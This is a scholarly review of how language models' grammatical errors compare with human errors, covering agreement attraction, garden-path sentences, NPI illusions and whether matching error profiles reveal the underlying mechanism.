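Some researchers argue that models' errors differ from human errors in kind. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked of each, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The sentences covered eight phenomena, including agreement attraction, NPIs, the order of adverbs and centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another. Each model judged every sentence ten times, for 2,400 answers in all. Eighty people judged the same sentences, each seeing only one of the phenomena.

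The last two columns below follow from the first two, because half of the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

None of the three models did better than chance (50%) on the ungrammatical sentences, while people did much better than chance on both grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

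The models also answered inconsistently when given the same sentence repeatedly. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer. On ungrammatical sentences, people were more consistent than the models, and people became more consistent when they saw a sentence again, while the models did not.

Dentella and colleagues argue that someone who has learned a rule of grammar applies it every time, apart from occasional lapses, so such unstable answers suggest that the models had not learned the rules. They also see signs that the models rely on word order. Agreement attraction was the only phenomenon where the models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences, and the researchers think a model could handle it by matching the verb to a noun that suits it in meaning. The models were at chance on grammatical sentences with centre embedding, despite their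 tendency to say "yes", and these sentences can look wrong to a reader who goes by word order.

Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, argue most directly that language models and people differ in kind. They describe ChatGPT accepting a sentence with an attraction error and then defending it by saying that "was" is in the past tense and agrees with the subject "sounds". They argue that a person might overlook the error in a careless moment but would never justify it like that, and they call this a difference in quality.

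The example shows ChatGPT producing something a fluent speaker would be very unlikely to say. It is weaker evidence about how the model processes agreement, because a model can give an answer and then generate a bad explanation that it didn't use to reach that answer.

The yes-bias and the instability are also poor evidence of a shortcut. A model that followed the nearest noun would give the same wrong answer to the same sentence every time. Dentella and colleagues suggest that the unstable answers reflect no consistent strategy, whether a correct rule or a faulty heuristic.

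Some of the instability may come from how chat models choose their words. They normally pick each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model always gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% for a certain sentence. It will say "no" about once in ten tries and switch answers between consecutive tries 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though its assessment of the sentence has not changed. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be random by design, but argue that the randomness should affect only the wording of an answer, not whether it is "yes" or "no". That is a reasonable demand to make of a product, but a test of grammatical knowledge based on it measures both what the model has learned and how the developer set it up to answer.

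### How much of the gap comes from the test

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the same sentences with a different measurement. They put each sentence in a minimal pair and compared the probabilities of the two sentences, so that the test would not require a model to interpret the phrase "grammatically correct".

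davinci2 and davinci3, which had scored 59.0% and 55.6% when asked, now scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding. People had trouble with centre embedding too, and judged only 47.1% of those sentences correctly. This weakens the argument that failing on them is a sign of relying on word order.

The probabilities also tracked human opinion sentence by sentence. The more surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the fewer people accepted it. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

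Some of the supposed human errors were also debatable. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted them. Hu and colleagues argue that English speakers differ over such sentences, so an answer that differs from the official one is not necessarily a mistake.

In a separate test, they changed only the prompt. People in the original study had pressed C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one, while the models had given open-ended answers. When the models were given the C-or-N instruction, the yes-bias disappeared in davinci3 but not in davinci2, and both models stayed close to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not listed, showed no yes-bias and were more accurate than people.

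So the wording of the prompt explains at least one model's bias but not the older models' low accuracy. The high scores came from comparing probabilities within pairs of sentences, a method that Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object to in *Reply to Hu et al*. People judged one sentence at a time, whereas the models only had to rank two nearly identical sentences, which is much easier. They found that even the best single surprisal cut-off for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 60% correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.

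The objection is fair about the task. People can notice that a sentence is wrong without comparing it to another, and a ranking cannot show that a model would detect the error in the same way. But a surprisal cut-off is a poor test of this, because surprisal also depends on a sentence's length and how rare its words are. A long grammatical sentence about a medieval manuscript might have a total surprisal of 120 bits, and a short ungrammatical one about a key only 40. No cut-off would classify both correctly, even for a model that always gave lower surprisal to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

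The pairs therefore show that the models had learned many of the contrasts they seemed to lack, but the prompted answers show that the older models could not reliably use what they had learned to judge a sentence on request.

A mismatch in preparation can have a similar effect. Lampinen (2024), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, re-examined earlier work in which models had seemed less reliable than people at agreement in nested clauses. The people had received instructions and training before the test, while the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen added a short prompt before each sentence, with much less content than the human training. Large models then consistently did better than the people had, and still did well on sentences with deeper nesting than the human experiment had included. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data also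 suggested that people may initially have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

A comparison cannot show whether people or models handle nesting better if only one of them gets training first. The prompt could have taught the models something they had not known, but the training given to people could have done the same.

Neither reply applies to the results on word order. Linzen and Leonard gave people and networks the same choice after the same sentence openings, and trained the networks for that task. Wilson and colleagues trained their models on the tense-changing task and forced them to choose between two forms of the verb, so the errors could not have come from a misunderstood instruction or a bias toward answering "yes".

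### When models do better than people

Models can also differ from people by making fewer mistakes. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models the same comprehension questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. Each person did two practice items and then answered one question about one sentence. The models first saw a few worked examples, none of which used the difficult structures.

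People correctly answered 28.3% of the questions about the difficult sentences. The table shows the three kinds of difficult sentences that are not garden-path sentences, with GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting.

| Sentence | Question | People correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | Who did the student like? | 32.3% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 36.9% | 100% |
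| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | Can you ignore head injuries? | 28.0% | 83% |

The gap was smaller on garden-path sentences, at 46.8% for GPT-5 and 25.8% for people. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the sentences in the table mainly strain working memory, and models have more of it than people do, while garden-path sentences require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They present this as a conjecture that still needs testing.

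People saw each word for 400 milliseconds and had five seconds to answer, with late answers counted as wrong, whereas a model has the whole sentence available while it answers. Some of the difference in accuracy must come from these different conditions.

But a difference in memory is to be expected. Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that models now differ from people largely because the models remember too much. A transformer can still access every earlier word, so it makes far fewer attraction errors than people do. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers slow down at "ate" because they struggle to tell which animal did the eating. Surprisal from language models does not predict the size of this slowdown.

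If good memory causes the mismatch, then weakening a model's memory should make it more like a person. Oh and Linzen cite several experiments in which surprisal matched human reading times better when researchers gave a model only the last few words or made it attend more to recent ones. For years, models also got better at predicting reading times as they became more accurate, but since about 2022, larger and more accurate models have predicted them worse.

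Differences in long-term memory add to the mismatch between models and people. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Many readers do not know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so the word "Tupelo" is less predictable for them than for a model.

None of this is evidence of a shortcut, because a model that finds the right subject where a person would lose track of it is doing what the grammar requires. But high accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, since a model might have memorised a famous test sentence.

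### Three kinds of divergence

"The model differs from people" can thus describe very different results. The table gives invented error rates for people and three models.

| Opening | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inscription on the door of the toilet | 1% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| The inscription on the doors of the toilet | 12% | 4% | 36% | 4% |
| The inscription on the door of the toilets | 4% | 1% | 12% | 12% |

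Model A makes fewer errors than people, and most of its errors occur where people's do. This does not support the claim that it uses a shortcut. It might keep better track of the subject than people do.

Model B makes three times as many errors as people in every condition, so structure affects it in the same way. In the retrieval account, a weaker subject cue could cause this increase, but so could falling back more often on whatever causes the errors in people. The extra errors therefore don't help to decide between a shortcut and an imperfect memory.

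Only Model C supports the view that errors people do not make reveal a shortcut. Its average error rate equals the human rate, but the noun next to the verb causes most of its errors. A better or worse memory of the human kind would shift all the error rates up or down without reversing their pattern. The T5 models resemble Model C in this respect, as do Linzen and Leonard's networks in their errors after relative clauses.

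Results are often a mixture. Linzen and Leonard's networks made fewer errors than people after prepositional phrases, and their overall pattern of errors differed from people's. Amouyal and colleagues found that a model may not show the human difference between hard and easy sentences either because it fails on both or because it succeeds on both, so a missing effect means little without the accuracy in each condition.

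Even a reversed error profile shows only that the model works differently from people, not that it is cruder. Linzen and Leonard's networks never made errors when the two nouns matched in number, although people sometimes did. This difference probably means only that networks don't have lapses of attention. The errors about the lion and the tigers are better evidence of a shortcut, because the expectation of short relative clauses predicted where errors would increase or decrease.

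## The view that error patterns alone cannot decide

Some researchers argue that neither a match nor a mismatch between a model's errors and people's errors reveals how the model works, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same errors. Most comparisons between models and people stop there, but Linzen and Leonard could test their explanation because they had named a specific rule, that relative clauses are short.

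### Why a match does not identify a mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023) make the general argument in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. They write mainly about neuroscience, where researchers compare neural networks with brain activity, but their reasoning also applies to behaviour. If a model works the way people do, its results should match human data. Researchers often reason in the opposite direction and conclude from matching results that the model works the way people do, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

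With attraction, the same mistake can support either reading:

- If a model retrieves subjects from an imperfect memory, it will show attraction. This model shows attraction, so it retrieves subjects from an imperfect memory.
- If a model follows the nearest noun, it will show attraction. This model shows attraction, so it follows the nearest noun.

Careful researchers avoid stating either argument so flatly. Michaelov and Arnett, for example, write only that uneven accuracy "may suggest" surface heuristics.

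Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one is clockwork and the other digital. You can't learn how one works by opening the other, or conclude that the digital clock needs winding because the clockwork one does. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when different mechanisms can do the same job.

Language tasks can have more than one solution too. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, studied a test of turning simple English sentences into formulas that record who did what to whom. Some researchers had assumed that success required building phrases inside phrases. Bruns hand-wrote a program that used only operations a transformer can perform and relied on 19 flat word patterns and a few extra rules. It got all 3,000 ordinary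 test sentences right.

To handle sentences like "The cat on the mat froze", the program needed a rule to skip nouns that follow a preposition when looking for who did the action. With that rule, it got 92.2% of a difficult set of such sentences right. So a system can avoid most attraction errors without building the nested phrases that linguists describe. This means a low error rate is no better evidence of a particular mechanism than human-like errors are.

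Mismatches with human data seem more informative than matches. If any model that works as people do must match the data, then a model that does not match must work differently. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies this reasoning to language models, arguing that a mismatch can count against a model as an account of human cognition, although a match cannot prove that the account is good.

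Guest and Martin point out that researchers rarely treat failures this way. When an imperceptible change to a photo of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, researchers usually conclude that the network needs different training or a different design. Guest and Martin cite Linzen and Leonard's agreement study as another case where researchers attributed the errors to the network's training or design.

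The argument from a mismatch also depends on the test and the linking hypothesis being sound. When Hu and colleagues changed the prompt, davinci3's yes-bias disappeared, so the original prompt had caused that mismatch.

### How much a detailed profile can add

Affirming the consequent is a fallacy in deduction, where the premises have to guarantee the conclusion. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives the example of Socrates, who is always in a foul mood when he gets up early. His foul mood does not prove that he got up early, since he may have other reasons for it. But most everyday reasoning is learning from experience, which only requires that his mood make it more likely that he got up early.

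Guest and Martin accept a version of this. They recommend inference to the best explanation, which has the same logical form as the fallacy, but warn that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they think their field may not have any yet.

The best reply to this view is that a model is less likely to match a detailed human error profile by chance than to match a single effect. The eight conditions that von der Malsburg and Padó tested give four comparisons between a singular and a plural attractor. In each comparison, the plural attractor can make the verb easier to process, make it harder or have no effect, so there are 81 possible patterns. If all were equally likely, a model would match the human pattern by chance once in 81 times, compared with once in three for a single comparison.

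But luck is not the only alternative. A result supports one explanation over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it tells us how far to change the odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if structure) / P(result if shortcut)

The table works through an invented example in which two explanations of a model's errors start out equally likely. "Structure" means that the model uses the subject but retrieves it imperfectly, and "shortcut" means that it follows the nearest noun. An effect of structural distance means that the middle noun causes more errors than the last one in phrases like "The inscription on the door of the toilets".

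| Result | Probability if structure | Probability if shortcut | Odds for structure multiplied by | Chance of structure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 47% |
| An effect of structural distance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% |
| No effect of structural distance | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 25% |

Agreement attraction errors barely change the odds between a nearest-noun rule and structural processing, because both predict them. Finding an effect of structural distance multiplies the odds in favor of structural processing by seven, because a nearest-noun rule would produce that effect only through some accident of the experiment.

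Several results can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Four independent results that each favour structure by 2 to 1 together favour it by 16 to 1. If all four have the same cause, they may provide little more evidence than one of them. Results from conditions that use the same sentences and the same model are rarely independent.

Some scientists go further and recommend not counting behaviour as evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to connect the two. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, restates this rule in terms of probability. Without such a reason, the behaviour is equally likely whether or not the system has the ability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio is close to 1 for attraction, but for an effect of structural distance it would be 1 only if some shortcut predicted the effect equally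 well.

It is easy to invent a rule that ignores sentence structure and still produces this pattern. Suppose that every plural noun makes a plural verb more likely, and that nouns nearer the start of the sentence have a stronger effect. This rule produces more errors from "doors" in "The inscription on the doors of the toilet" than from "toilets" in "The inscription on the door of the toilets". The factor of seven is therefore evidence against the nearest-noun rule but not against this one. Sentences where the subject does not come first could test the new rule, but then someone might think of another. An error profile can rule out particular shortcuts, but not all of them.

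Another reply is that there may not be many possible mechanisms. There are many ways to build a clock because telling the time is easy. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) develop the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no spare parts, and their final layers are the same up to a linear transformation, then their earlier layers must also match, down to individual units. They conclude that for solutions like these, similarity between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

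The proof covers transformers too, but in them the detailed match holds only inside certain components. It also assumes that training does not lead networks into rare exceptional cases. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to check this assumption and the one about spare parts.

The theorem also assumes final layers that match across the whole task, and an error profile, which is only a handful of error rates, falls well short of showing that. Agreement in ordinary text isn't especially hard either, since Linzen and colleagues' network usually got it right from the common nouns alone. If the theory applies to language models at all, it is a reason to test them on many difficult constructions at once.

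### Errors copied from the training text

von der Malsburg and Padó raise a third possibility: models may show attraction only because people's attraction errors appear in the text they learn from. A model that predicts text perfectly has to predict the mistakes in it as well. Suppose that writers use "are" eight times as often after "The key to the cabinets" as after "The key to the cabinet". A perfect predictor would learn that difference and show the same 3-bit attraction effect as the imaginary model in the first section. It might identify every subject correctly and never forget one.

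The possibility that a model copies errors from its training text is a serious problem for arguments from matching error profiles. If writers' errors depend on structural distance, a model that copies them will show the same dependence. Testing more conditions would not help, because copying and imperfect retrieval would predict the same result in each. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to show human garden-path effects, so training can produce human-like difficulty.

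von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that copying could explain why models from the same family made more similar predictions than models from different families. But models in a family usually share a design and a way of splitting words into tokens as well as training text, so the similarity is weak evidence for copying.

Copying human errors also cannot explain every model error. As long as most writers get the verb right, a model that copies them will give the correct verb the higher probability. Copying therefore doesn't explain why Michaelov and Arnett's models, midway through training, often gave the wrong verb the higher probability after a singular subject with a plural attractor. Nor does it explain errors that people do not make, such as those of Linzen and Leonard's networks on the sentences about the lion and the tigers. The copying explanation is most plausible for a fully trained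 model that usually chooses the right verb but gives the wrong one a little too much probability.

Models can learn to reproduce mistakes. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes transformers trained on sentences from an invented grammar, some of them deliberately corrupted. After a corrupted opening, the models made further grammatical mistakes, a learned behavior the paper calls a "mode switch". If models copy attraction errors in the same way, the effect should be larger after a carelessly written paragraph than after an edited one.

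Bruns's work shows that attraction-like errors can also arise when the training data contains no human errors to copy. Besides writing the program, Bruns examined ten small transformers trained on the same task. Their training sentences were synthetic, and prepositional phrases appeared only after objects, as in "The boy saw the cat on the mat". The test sentences put these phrases after subjects. In 765 cases, the model's only mistake was in the part of the formula that identifies who acted. In 740 of these, it chose the prepositional-phrase noun closest to the verb.

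The task was not verb agreement, and the models had never seen a subject with a prepositional phrase attached, while a model trained on ordinary English has seen millions. The result shows that this kind of error can arise without copying, but not how much copying contributes to attraction in larger models.

One way to find out is to count the errors in a training corpus and compare their frequency with the probabilities the model gives. The count would have to allow for mistakes by the software that identifies the subject of each sentence. If writers made a real error in 1% of the relevant sentences and the software misidentified the subject in another 1%, about half the errors it reported would be false.

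A more direct test is to correct the attraction errors in the training corpus, retrain the model from the same starting values and measure attraction again. If copying is the whole explanation, the effect should disappear. If the effect stays the same size, copying contributes little. Von der Malsburg and Padó leave the analysis of training data to future work, and no published study appears to have counted attraction errors in a model's corpus or retrained the model on a corrected one.

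In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a method suited to this kind of experiment. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, including agreement across a distracting noun. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a particular prediction, to find and remove the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences. Finally, they retrained the models and compared the results with those from removing similar sentences at random.

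Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

Dai and colleagues looked for the sources of correct grammar, but the same method could trace the training sentences that make "are" more probable after "The key to the cabinets". If most of them contain agreement errors, that would support copying. If most are correct sentences with a plural noun next to a plural verb, the model has probably learned a shortcut or come to rely on number as a retrieval cue. Their results are a reason not to look only at sentences that resemble the test. Such direct evidence was most common for agreement across a distracting noun, and even there it made up only about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall.

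### The questions that could decide

The four positions disagree about more than how to read an error profile, and evidence of other kinds bears on several of their disagreements:

- Where do people's own errors come from? If people make attraction errors because they use shortcuts themselves, a human-like profile is no defence against the charge that a model does too. If they follow the grammar but sometimes retrieve the wrong noun, the same profile is compatible with a model that tracks structure.
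- Does the match hold across constructions? A model that shares the human mechanism should resemble people in relative clauses as well as in prepositional phrases. A match in only one of them could come from a narrower rule, or from errors that happen to be common in text.
- What do the model's internals show? Researchers can open a model in a way they cannot open a person, and change a circuit, a small set of components, to see whether agreement depends on it.
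- Does the profile predict failure on unfamiliar sentences? On contracts full of mismatched nouns, a model that tracks structure and copies an occasional human slip should do almost as well as before, unlike one that follows the nearest noun.

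## Whether people's own errors come from shortcuts

A model that makes the same errors as people may be using the same shortcut, but only if people's errors come from one. The evidence that they do is stronger for some errors than for others.

### Agreement attraction

The two main theories of attraction agree that people build the structure of the sentence. They disagree about where the subject's number goes wrong.

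In the first theory, people store the subject's number wrongly. "The key to the cabinets" contains a smaller phrase, "the cabinets", whose plural marking sometimes spreads upwards, one grammatical level at a time, until the whole phrase counts as plural. Psycholinguists call this feature percolation. It explains why a noun deeper inside the phrase causes fewer errors, since its plural marking has more levels to cross. If singular is just the absence of plural marking, percolation also explains why "The keys to the cabinet" causes so few errors, since "cabinet" has no marking to spread.

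Eberhard, Cutting and Bock (2005) developed a related model, marking and morphing, in which a phrase can be more or less plural. A speaker first marks the subject phrase as singular or plural according to what it refers to. Number information from the individual words then spreads through the phrase and can make it more plural.

In the second theory, cue-based retrieval, the reader stores "key" correctly as a singular subject and makes the mistake later, when the verb sets off a search of memory.

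Grammatical sentences can help distinguish the theories. If readers sometimes store a singular subject as plural before they reach the verb, "was" should look wrong to them as often as "were" looks right. Wagers and colleagues tested this in seven experiments. In the last, 16 people read sentences one word at a time, at 300 milliseconds per word, and had two seconds to judge each sentence.

| Sentence | Judged acceptable |
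|---|---|
| The key to the cell was rusty | 93% |
| The key to the cells was rusty | 91% |
| The key to the cell were rusty | 25% |
| The key to the cells were rusty | 55% |

The plural attractor raised acceptance of the wrong verb by 30 percentage points. If it had done this by making the stored subject plural, acceptance of the right verb should also have fallen by about 30 points, to 63%. It fell by 2 points, which is not a reliable difference.

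Wagers and colleagues also tested sentences in which the attractor does not come between the subject and the verb, such as "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly will probably win a Grammy", where "reviewer" is the subject of "praise". The wrong verb slowed reading of the next word by 62 milliseconds when the sentence began with "The musician", but by only 10 milliseconds, which was not reliable, when it began with "The musicians". Percolation does not easily explain this result, because the plural marking would have to travel down into the relative clause instead of up.

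The nearest-noun rule fits the evidence even less well. A reader who followed it would compare "praise" with "reviewer" and notice the error every time. For similar evidence from speech, Wagers and colleagues cite an experiment by Vigliocco and Nicol. People made about as many errors in questions like "Are the helicopter for the flights safe?" as in statements, although the noun nearest to the verb in the question is the subject. Other researchers have found small effects of linear distance in speech.

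These results are also consistent with a cruder shortcut, checking only whether any plural noun has appeared. A reader who did this would miss the error about the musicians. The main evidence against this rule comes from speech, where structural distance affects the error rate. In reading, the attractor's benefit was at least as large in the first experiment with relative clauses (58 milliseconds) as in the two with prepositional phrases (32 and 58), even though "musicians" is structurally further from the subject. Readers may therefore be less sensitive to structure than speakers when looking for a noun to match the verb.

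Wagers and colleagues leave open whether that search happens at every verb or only when the verb clashes with the number the reader expected. Schlueter, Parker and Lau (2019), in *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation*, favour the idea that a clash triggers the search. They conclude that readers who retrieve the wrong noun seldom misunderstand the sentence as a result. The mistake seems to affect the check on the verb's form but not the reader's understanding of who did what.

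Later work has challenged the imbalance between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Hammerly, Staub and Dillon (2019), in *The Grammaticality Asymmetry in Agreement Attraction Reflects Response Bias*, attribute it to a bias toward answering "acceptable". People who expect most sentences to be acceptable need a strong reason to reject one, so a slight doubt about "was" does not change their answer. When the researchers reduced this bias, attraction also appeared in grammatical sentences. Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2024), in *Agreement Attraction in Grammatical Sentences and the Role of the Task*, link the effect to the task people are given.

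A rough calculation suggests that bias accounts for only part of the imbalance in Wagers and colleagues' data. It assumes that the impression a sentence makes varies along a bell curve, that people accept the sentence when the impression is above some threshold, and that a plural attractor always shifts the impression by the same amount. Under these assumptions, the shift that raises acceptance of the wrong verb from 25% to 55% would lower acceptance of the right one from 93% to about 75%, but Wagers and colleagues observed 91%. It is also not obvious that a habit of answering "acceptable" would affect reading times, which involve no judgement.

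But their results show a hint of attraction in grammatical sentences. In one reading experiment, people answered 94% of comprehension questions correctly after grammatical sentences with a singular attractor and 85% after those with a plural one. Wagers and colleagues suggest that plural nouns may make a sentence harder to put together at the end, or that some tasks lead people to reconstruct the sentence and confuse the nouns as they do so.

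If the challengers are right, theories in which people store the subject's number wrongly become more plausible. But a reader who stores "key" as plural, like one who retrieves "cabinets" by mistake, has still represented a subject and tried to make the verb agree with it. Either way, human attraction is poor evidence of a shortcut, and the nearest-noun rule in particular does not describe people.

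### Garden-path sentences

People who recover from a garden path often keep part of the meaning they should have given up. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, showed students sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked, "Did Bill hunt the deer?" At first "the deer" looks like the object of "hunted", but the reader then has to reinterpret it as the subject of "ran". This leaves what Bill hunted unstated, so the correct answer is "no".

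When 36 students read the sentences at their own pace, they wrongly answered "yes" 29% of the time. They did so 11% of the time after "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", which never suggests that Bill hunted the deer. A longer description of the deer ("the deer that was brown and graceful") raised these rates to 44% and 16%. Students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

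A sensible reader might still guess that a hunter near a deer was hunting it. To rule out such guesses, Christianson and colleagues used verbs like "dress". "Anna dressed" means that Anna dressed herself, so a reader who has fully corrected the sentence has no reason to think that she dressed anyone else. The table shows how often 16 students wrongly answered "yes" to "Did Anna dress the baby?" and "Did Susan write the letter?" (The original sentences included a longer description of the baby and the letter.)

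| Sentence | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed | 57% |
| While Anna dressed, the baby spit up on the bed | 12% |
| While Susan wrote the letter fell off the table | 72% |
| While Susan wrote, the letter fell off the table | 42% |

The comma prevents the initial misreading, but with "wrote", students often still inferred that Susan had written the letter. With "dressed", they rarely made such an inference with the comma there, so most of the wrong answers without the comma must come from the misreading itself.

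In another experiment, students read about Harry, who was chewing while a steak fell to the floor. When the wording led them to assume at first that Harry was chewing the steak, they correctly answered 88% of the time that the steak had fallen, but they also said 62% of the time that he had chewed it. They had evidently understood that the steak fell without giving up their first reading.

Christianson and colleagues conclude that readers repair the sentence only until it seems to make sense. Once "fell" has a subject, the urgent problem is gone, and the old object of "chewed" stays in place. This became one of the main pieces of evidence for good-enough processing. They connect it with other lapses, such as answering "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (It was Noah.)

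In Christianson and colleagues' account, readers still build structure, but in two steps that give inconsistent results. Readers could reach the same answers with two surface rules, taking the noun after a verb as its object and the noun before a verb as its subject. Applied to "Harry chewed the steak fell", these rules have Harry chewing the steak and the steak falling. They would also explain why students made more errors after "chewed the steak that was brown and juicy" (73%) than after "chewed the brown and juicy steak" (51%), because "steak" is closer to "chewed" in the first phrase. Christianson and colleagues instead argue that readers cling to a misreading more firmly the longer they have held it.

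The reading times are evidence against the surface rules. Students took 6.3 seconds to read the sentences without a comma and 5.4 seconds for those with one. Someone who applied each rule separately would have no conflict to resolve, and so no obvious reason to slow down, although a comma may also speed up reading in other ways.

Researchers also disagree about how fully readers repair an initial misreading. Readers might never build the correct structure, or they might build it without erasing the wrong one. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, used eye tracking to separate these possibilities and attributed the misreadings to competition between the two structures. On that view, readers err because they fail to clear away the old analysis, which is closer to a memory problem than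 to shallow reading.

Lingering misreadings therefore support shallow processing more than attraction does, but they suggest that readers left a repair unfinished more than that they followed a surface rule. A clearer human shortcut appears in sentences without a garden path. Christianson and colleagues describe experiments in which listeners who heard "The dog was bitten by the man" tended to understand that the dog had bitten the man. The sentence is grammatically unambiguous, and listeners apparently let the more likely event override the grammar.

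### The NPI illusion

The obvious shortcut behind the NPI illusion, accepting "ever" whenever a negation has appeared earlier, predicts more errors than people make. For example, "did not" in the relative clause causes no illusion. *What could go wrong?*, a dissertation with sixteen experiments on the illusion, also finds it more restricted than researchers had thought.

The classic illusion disappears when people have unlimited time. Parker and Phillips (2016) showed in *Negative Polarity Illusions and the Format of Hierarchical Encodings in Memory* that it can also disappear under time pressure. According to Zhang and Gibson's summary of their results, this happens when more words separate "no" from "ever", as in "The journalists that no editors recommended thought that the readers would ever understand".

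A simple rule about earlier negation would predict the same result at either distance. Cue-based retrieval also has trouble explaining the effect of distance. In an early retrieval account, "ever" triggers a search for a negation in the right structural position, and the search sometimes returns the misplaced "no" because it is a negation. Simulations based on this account failed to reproduce the illusion's disappearance at longer distances.

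Parker and Phillips argue that the stored form of a sentence changes as the reader processes it. Soon after "no editors", the negation is still available by itself and can wrongly support "ever". Once the reader has combined the negation with the rest of its clause, it can no longer do so. In *The Cognitive Basis for Encoding and Navigating Linguistic Structure*, Parker reports simulations in which this illusion appears and disappears within a single memory system, and argues that linguistic illusions have no common cause.

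Another explanation is that readers infer a contrast. "The red apples are sweet" can suggest that the other apples are not. Similarly, a sentence about authors whom no critics recommended might suggest that the other authors have not ever received acknowledgment, and "ever" would be acceptable in that implied sentence. But a sentence about authors whom the critics did not recommend should suggest the same contrast, and it produces no illusion.

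Noisy-channel inference gives the reader more credit. Writers make slips and readers mishear or misremember, so a reader weighs what the writer probably meant against how easily it could have turned into the words on the page:

P(intended sentence | words on the page) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(words on the page | intended sentence)

Suppose that a reader thinks "No authors that the critics recommended have ever..." is 200 times as likely a thing to mean as the ungrammatical version. If "no" and "the" trade places once in 1,000 sentences, the odds that they have done so here are 200 × 1/1,000, or 0.2 to 1, and the reader should trust the page. If the two words trade places once in 100 sentences, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a swap. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the small chance that a sentence escapes any error.)

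Zhang and Gibson place the noise in the reader's memory. They build on the idea that people forget the most predictable words of a complicated sentence, usually small grammatical ones, and fill them in from their knowledge of the language. This idea already explained why people accept "The apartment that the maid who the cleaning service sent over was well-decorated", where "the maid" has no verb. A reader who misremembers "that the maid" as "of the maid" has a complete sentence.

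In the NPI illusion, the reader would swap the words in front of "authors" and "critics". Zhang and Gibson reasoned that similar words should be easier to swap. They measured similarity by how alike the two words' contexts are, with a maximum score of 1. "Few" and "many" scored 0.83, "few" and "most" 0.72, and the classic pair, "no" and "the", only 0.52.

They then ran six experiments, each with about 50 people, who rated sentences from 1 to 7 without a time limit. The table shows how much higher people rated the illusion sentence than a matching sentence with no negation. The figures are on the statistical model's scale, where 0 means no illusion.

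| Illusion sentence | Illusion strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Many authors that few critics recommended... | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| Most authors that few critics recommended... | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| All authors that few critics recommended... | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| The authors that few critics recommended... | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.35 |
| All authors that no critics recommended... | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
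| Many authors that no critics recommended... | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.25 |

Illusion strength correlated with similarity at 0.88 across seven pairs of words. Under this account, "did not" causes no illusion because "not" cannot swap positions with "the", and time pressure strengthens the illusion because people have less time to store the sentence accurately.

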